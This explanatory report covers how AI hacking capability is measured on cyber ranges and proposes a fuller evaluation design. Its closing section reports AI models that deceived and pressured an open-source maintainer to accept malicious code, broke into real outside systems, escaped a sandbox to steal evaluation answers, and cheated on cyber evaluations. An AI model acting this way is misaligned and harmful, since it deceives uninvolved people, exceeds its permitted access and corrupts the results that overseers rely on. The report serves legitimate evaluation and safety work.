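Tests on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, can replace some of these guesses with measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, a task AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts in the spring of 2026. The same version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

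AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports the newest results, from a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per solution was about $168.

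GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies with 95% confidence that it succeeds on this network at least 78% of the time. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because they all attacked the same one. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they began roughly where an attacker who already had a foothold would. AISI still regards the result as a minimum for what these models can do. It had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could get from them.

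The result bears directly on Critical, OpenAI's top risk level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal, or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many such systems without human help. In August, OpenAI could not rule this out for Astra. Thesis9 reports that the company's November documentation places both GPT-6.2 models at the Critical level and that AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating. A range is a good way to test whether a model meets this definition because the definition covers only what a model can do, not how many people would use it this way, whom they would attack or what the victims would lose.

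None of these ranges had a security team to detect and respond to the attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) showed how much such a team can matter in 2026, when its human specialists attacked a government body and a water utility. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that they got into both, but that the utility quickly isolated the intrusion while the government body failed to act on its alerts. In a range without defenders, both organizations would have looked equally easy to attack. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) gives the utility's response times for the affected machines as 10, 2 and 20 minutes. The two accounts differ on how far the specialists got at the utility, with IntelFusions describing them as reaching its most sensitive systems too.

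Avoiding detection may also be the skill that has improved least. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evasion, up from 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. That doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, since the two organizations used different targets and may mean different things by "hardened". But a range with no defenders mainly tests the skills that models have nearly mastered, so it could exaggerate the danger to a company with an alert security team.

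For targeted attacks, the lack of real users in these tests matters as much as the lack of defenders. The Last Ones starts after the attacker has gained access, so it doesn't test whether a model can deceive an employee. Zero Energy has no real users either. The evaluator chooses the victim in both tests, so neither score measures whether AI helps attackers find the companies and employees most worth attacking.

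### A design for the whole attack

The design proposed below builds on CSIS's recommendation that evaluators compare what novices, experts, organizations and states can achieve with and without a model.

The evaluator would begin with losses and work backward to the attacks that could cause them. The list would include a $50 million fraudulent transfer, a factory that can't operate for a month and a theft of irreplaceable research. Murray and colleagues instead favored scenarios that had been common in the past, which is sensible for estimating ordinary harm but could exclude something like the Bybit theft, which had few precedents. The list should also include a few self-spreading attacks like NotPetya, because an evaluator who tests only targeted attacks can't tell whether they are the worst ones.

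The next step is to group the scenarios by the value of the target and the skill of the attacker. An attacker's skill determines the starting access, the tools and how much computing the attacker can afford. The amount of computing makes a large difference. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its short hacking tasks to keep results comparable over time, but allows up to 100 million on its ranges. It found that recent models would probably keep improving beyond that. A score at one token limit therefore applies to attackers who can afford about that much computing, and a state could afford far more than a lone criminal.

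The evaluator would then test more of the severe scenarios than their real frequency justifies and correct for this afterward, as in importance sampling. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Value of target | Share of real attacks | Loss per success | Success without AI | Success with AI | Added loss per attack launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | $10,000 | 20% | 30% | $980 |
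| Medium | 1.9% | $1 million | 6% | 10% | $760 |
| High | 0.1% | $50 million | 2% | 4% | $1,000 |

The last column averages over all attacks, so the three rows add up to $2,740. Only one in a thousand attacks is on a high-value target, but these attacks contribute over a third of the added harm. If the evaluator drew 300 scenarios in proportion to real attacks, they would have a 74% chance of drawing no attacks on high-value targets. Testing 100 scenarios from each group avoids this, and the evaluator can then multiply each group's results by its share of real attacks.

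Nobody knows those shares precisely, so evaluators should publish results for each group separately. Others could then apply different weights without repeating the test.

The fictional company needs people as well as computers, so volunteers could play its finance staff, with realistic payment limits and a routine for checking unusual requests, while a security team watches the network. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI agent took over both test networks when nobody defended them. Running every scenario with and without defenders would show how much they reduce an attacker's success. To test how well the attacker chooses victims, the evaluator could create many fictional companies and employees of known value and measure how much more valuable the attacker's picks are than the average.

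A test can measure what the model adds only if some attackers work without it. AISI's 20-hour estimate is useful for judging how difficult a range is, but it can't replace a comparison group because it doesn't show how many attackers would succeed. A fuller test would compare skilled people using existing tools, similar people who also have the new model, and the model working alone.

The human groups would account for most of the cost. With the success rates in the last row of the table, an evaluator would need about 1,140 attempts per group to detect the rise from 2% to 4%. At $168 per attempt, a group of AI agent attempts would cost about $190,000. If a person needs 20 hours per attempt and earns $100 an hour, a group of human attempts would cost about $2.3 million. An evaluator with less money could use people only in the groups where a success would be most harmful, and accept that the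 test would detect only large effects.

Recording partial progress gets more information from each attempt. In a joint test with AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. The same average could come from ten runs that all stalled about halfway, but one of Kimi K3's ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the evaluator should report how far each run got. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that a run may stall because the model lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan, so someone also has to read what the model did.

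A model can make progress on an exploit without reaching its most severe stage. CAISI and AISI also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Models earn credit for successive stages of an exploit, and the last and most severe is running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but never reached that stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A reader who saw only the overall score might wrongly assume that Kimi K3 could fully exploit about a third of the flaws.

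Measuring partial progress also makes rare successes easier to estimate. If 5% of attackers get into the company, 10% of those reach the payment system and 20% of those get a false transfer approved, the whole attack succeeds once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator would need thousands of complete attempts to measure that rate well, but could measure each stage with a few hundred by starting some attackers partway through. AISI plans something similar for the next version of Zero Energy, with one starting point outside the network and one inside. Starting fresh at a later stage may be too easy, because a real attacker who got in clumsily may have alerted the defenders. Later stages should therefore begin in the state that earlier attackers left behind.

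Finally, people outside the testing team should judge severity. Insurance claims specialists, for example, could set a range of costs for each possible outcome in advance. Other judges would then record which outcome each attacker reached, without knowing whether the attacker had used AI.

### Consent, secrecy and scarce testers

Tests can't be fully realistic, mainly because evaluators can't attack people who haven't agreed to it. A real chief executive would behave more naturally than a volunteer who knows about the study, but deceiving one without permission could cause the harm that the test is meant to measure. A power company also can't consent for customers who would lose electricity if a test went wrong. Murray and colleagues note that nobody could run a realistic experiment in which the best state hackers attack espionage targets with and without AI.

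Organizations can consent to attacks on their own systems. AISI had several leading models spend two weeks searching for faults in a test copy of its own research platform. The models found real configuration faults, which AISI fixed. Testing a copy of a real system is more realistic than using an invented network, and it avoids the risk of interrupting live work. But it covers only one organization, and a research institute's systems may have little in common with those of a bank or a water company.

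Publishing the severe scenarios would let developers game the test and might show criminals which attacks work, but if everything stays secret, outsiders can't check whether the scenarios or their weights are reasonable. CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough about methods and limitations for an audit without publishing instructions that would help an attacker. For the design above, an evaluator could publish the groups, weights, estimated losses and results, and let an independent auditor inspect the networks and the record of each attack.

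Building realistic targets takes longer than attacking them. According to Thesis9, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used. At that rate, 100 different networks would take the same team more than 40 years. An evaluator could make many versions of one network with different staff, software and amounts of money, but a model that finds a way into one version will probably get into others. Skilled people are also hard to recruit. Only nine of the 43 experts Murray and colleagues invited took part in a study that asked for estimates, and recruiting people to spend 20 hours on an attack would be harder.

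### When a test reaches real people

Realistic tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could work as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people and organizations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

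In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. The agent had carried out much of a targeted attack, including the research and deception that cyber ranges usually leave out, but against someone who had never agreed to take part in a test.

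AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, but a test can also have it by accident. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cyber tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

A test can also fail when the agent breaks out of it. CSIS describes how OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw in their isolated test environment, got onto the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their own evaluation. Besides harming the victim, this makes the score unreliable, because a model that steals the answer gets the same score as one that solves the problem. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations.

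AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitors that can stop an agent while it works. Zero Energy ran without internet access, which made the test safer but less realistic, since a human attacker could look up the victim's staff or download a tool. To test targeted fraud, an evaluator could build a closed copy of the relevant parts of the internet, with company websites, staff profiles and working email. An agent searching for someone to deceive would then find only invented people and volunteers.
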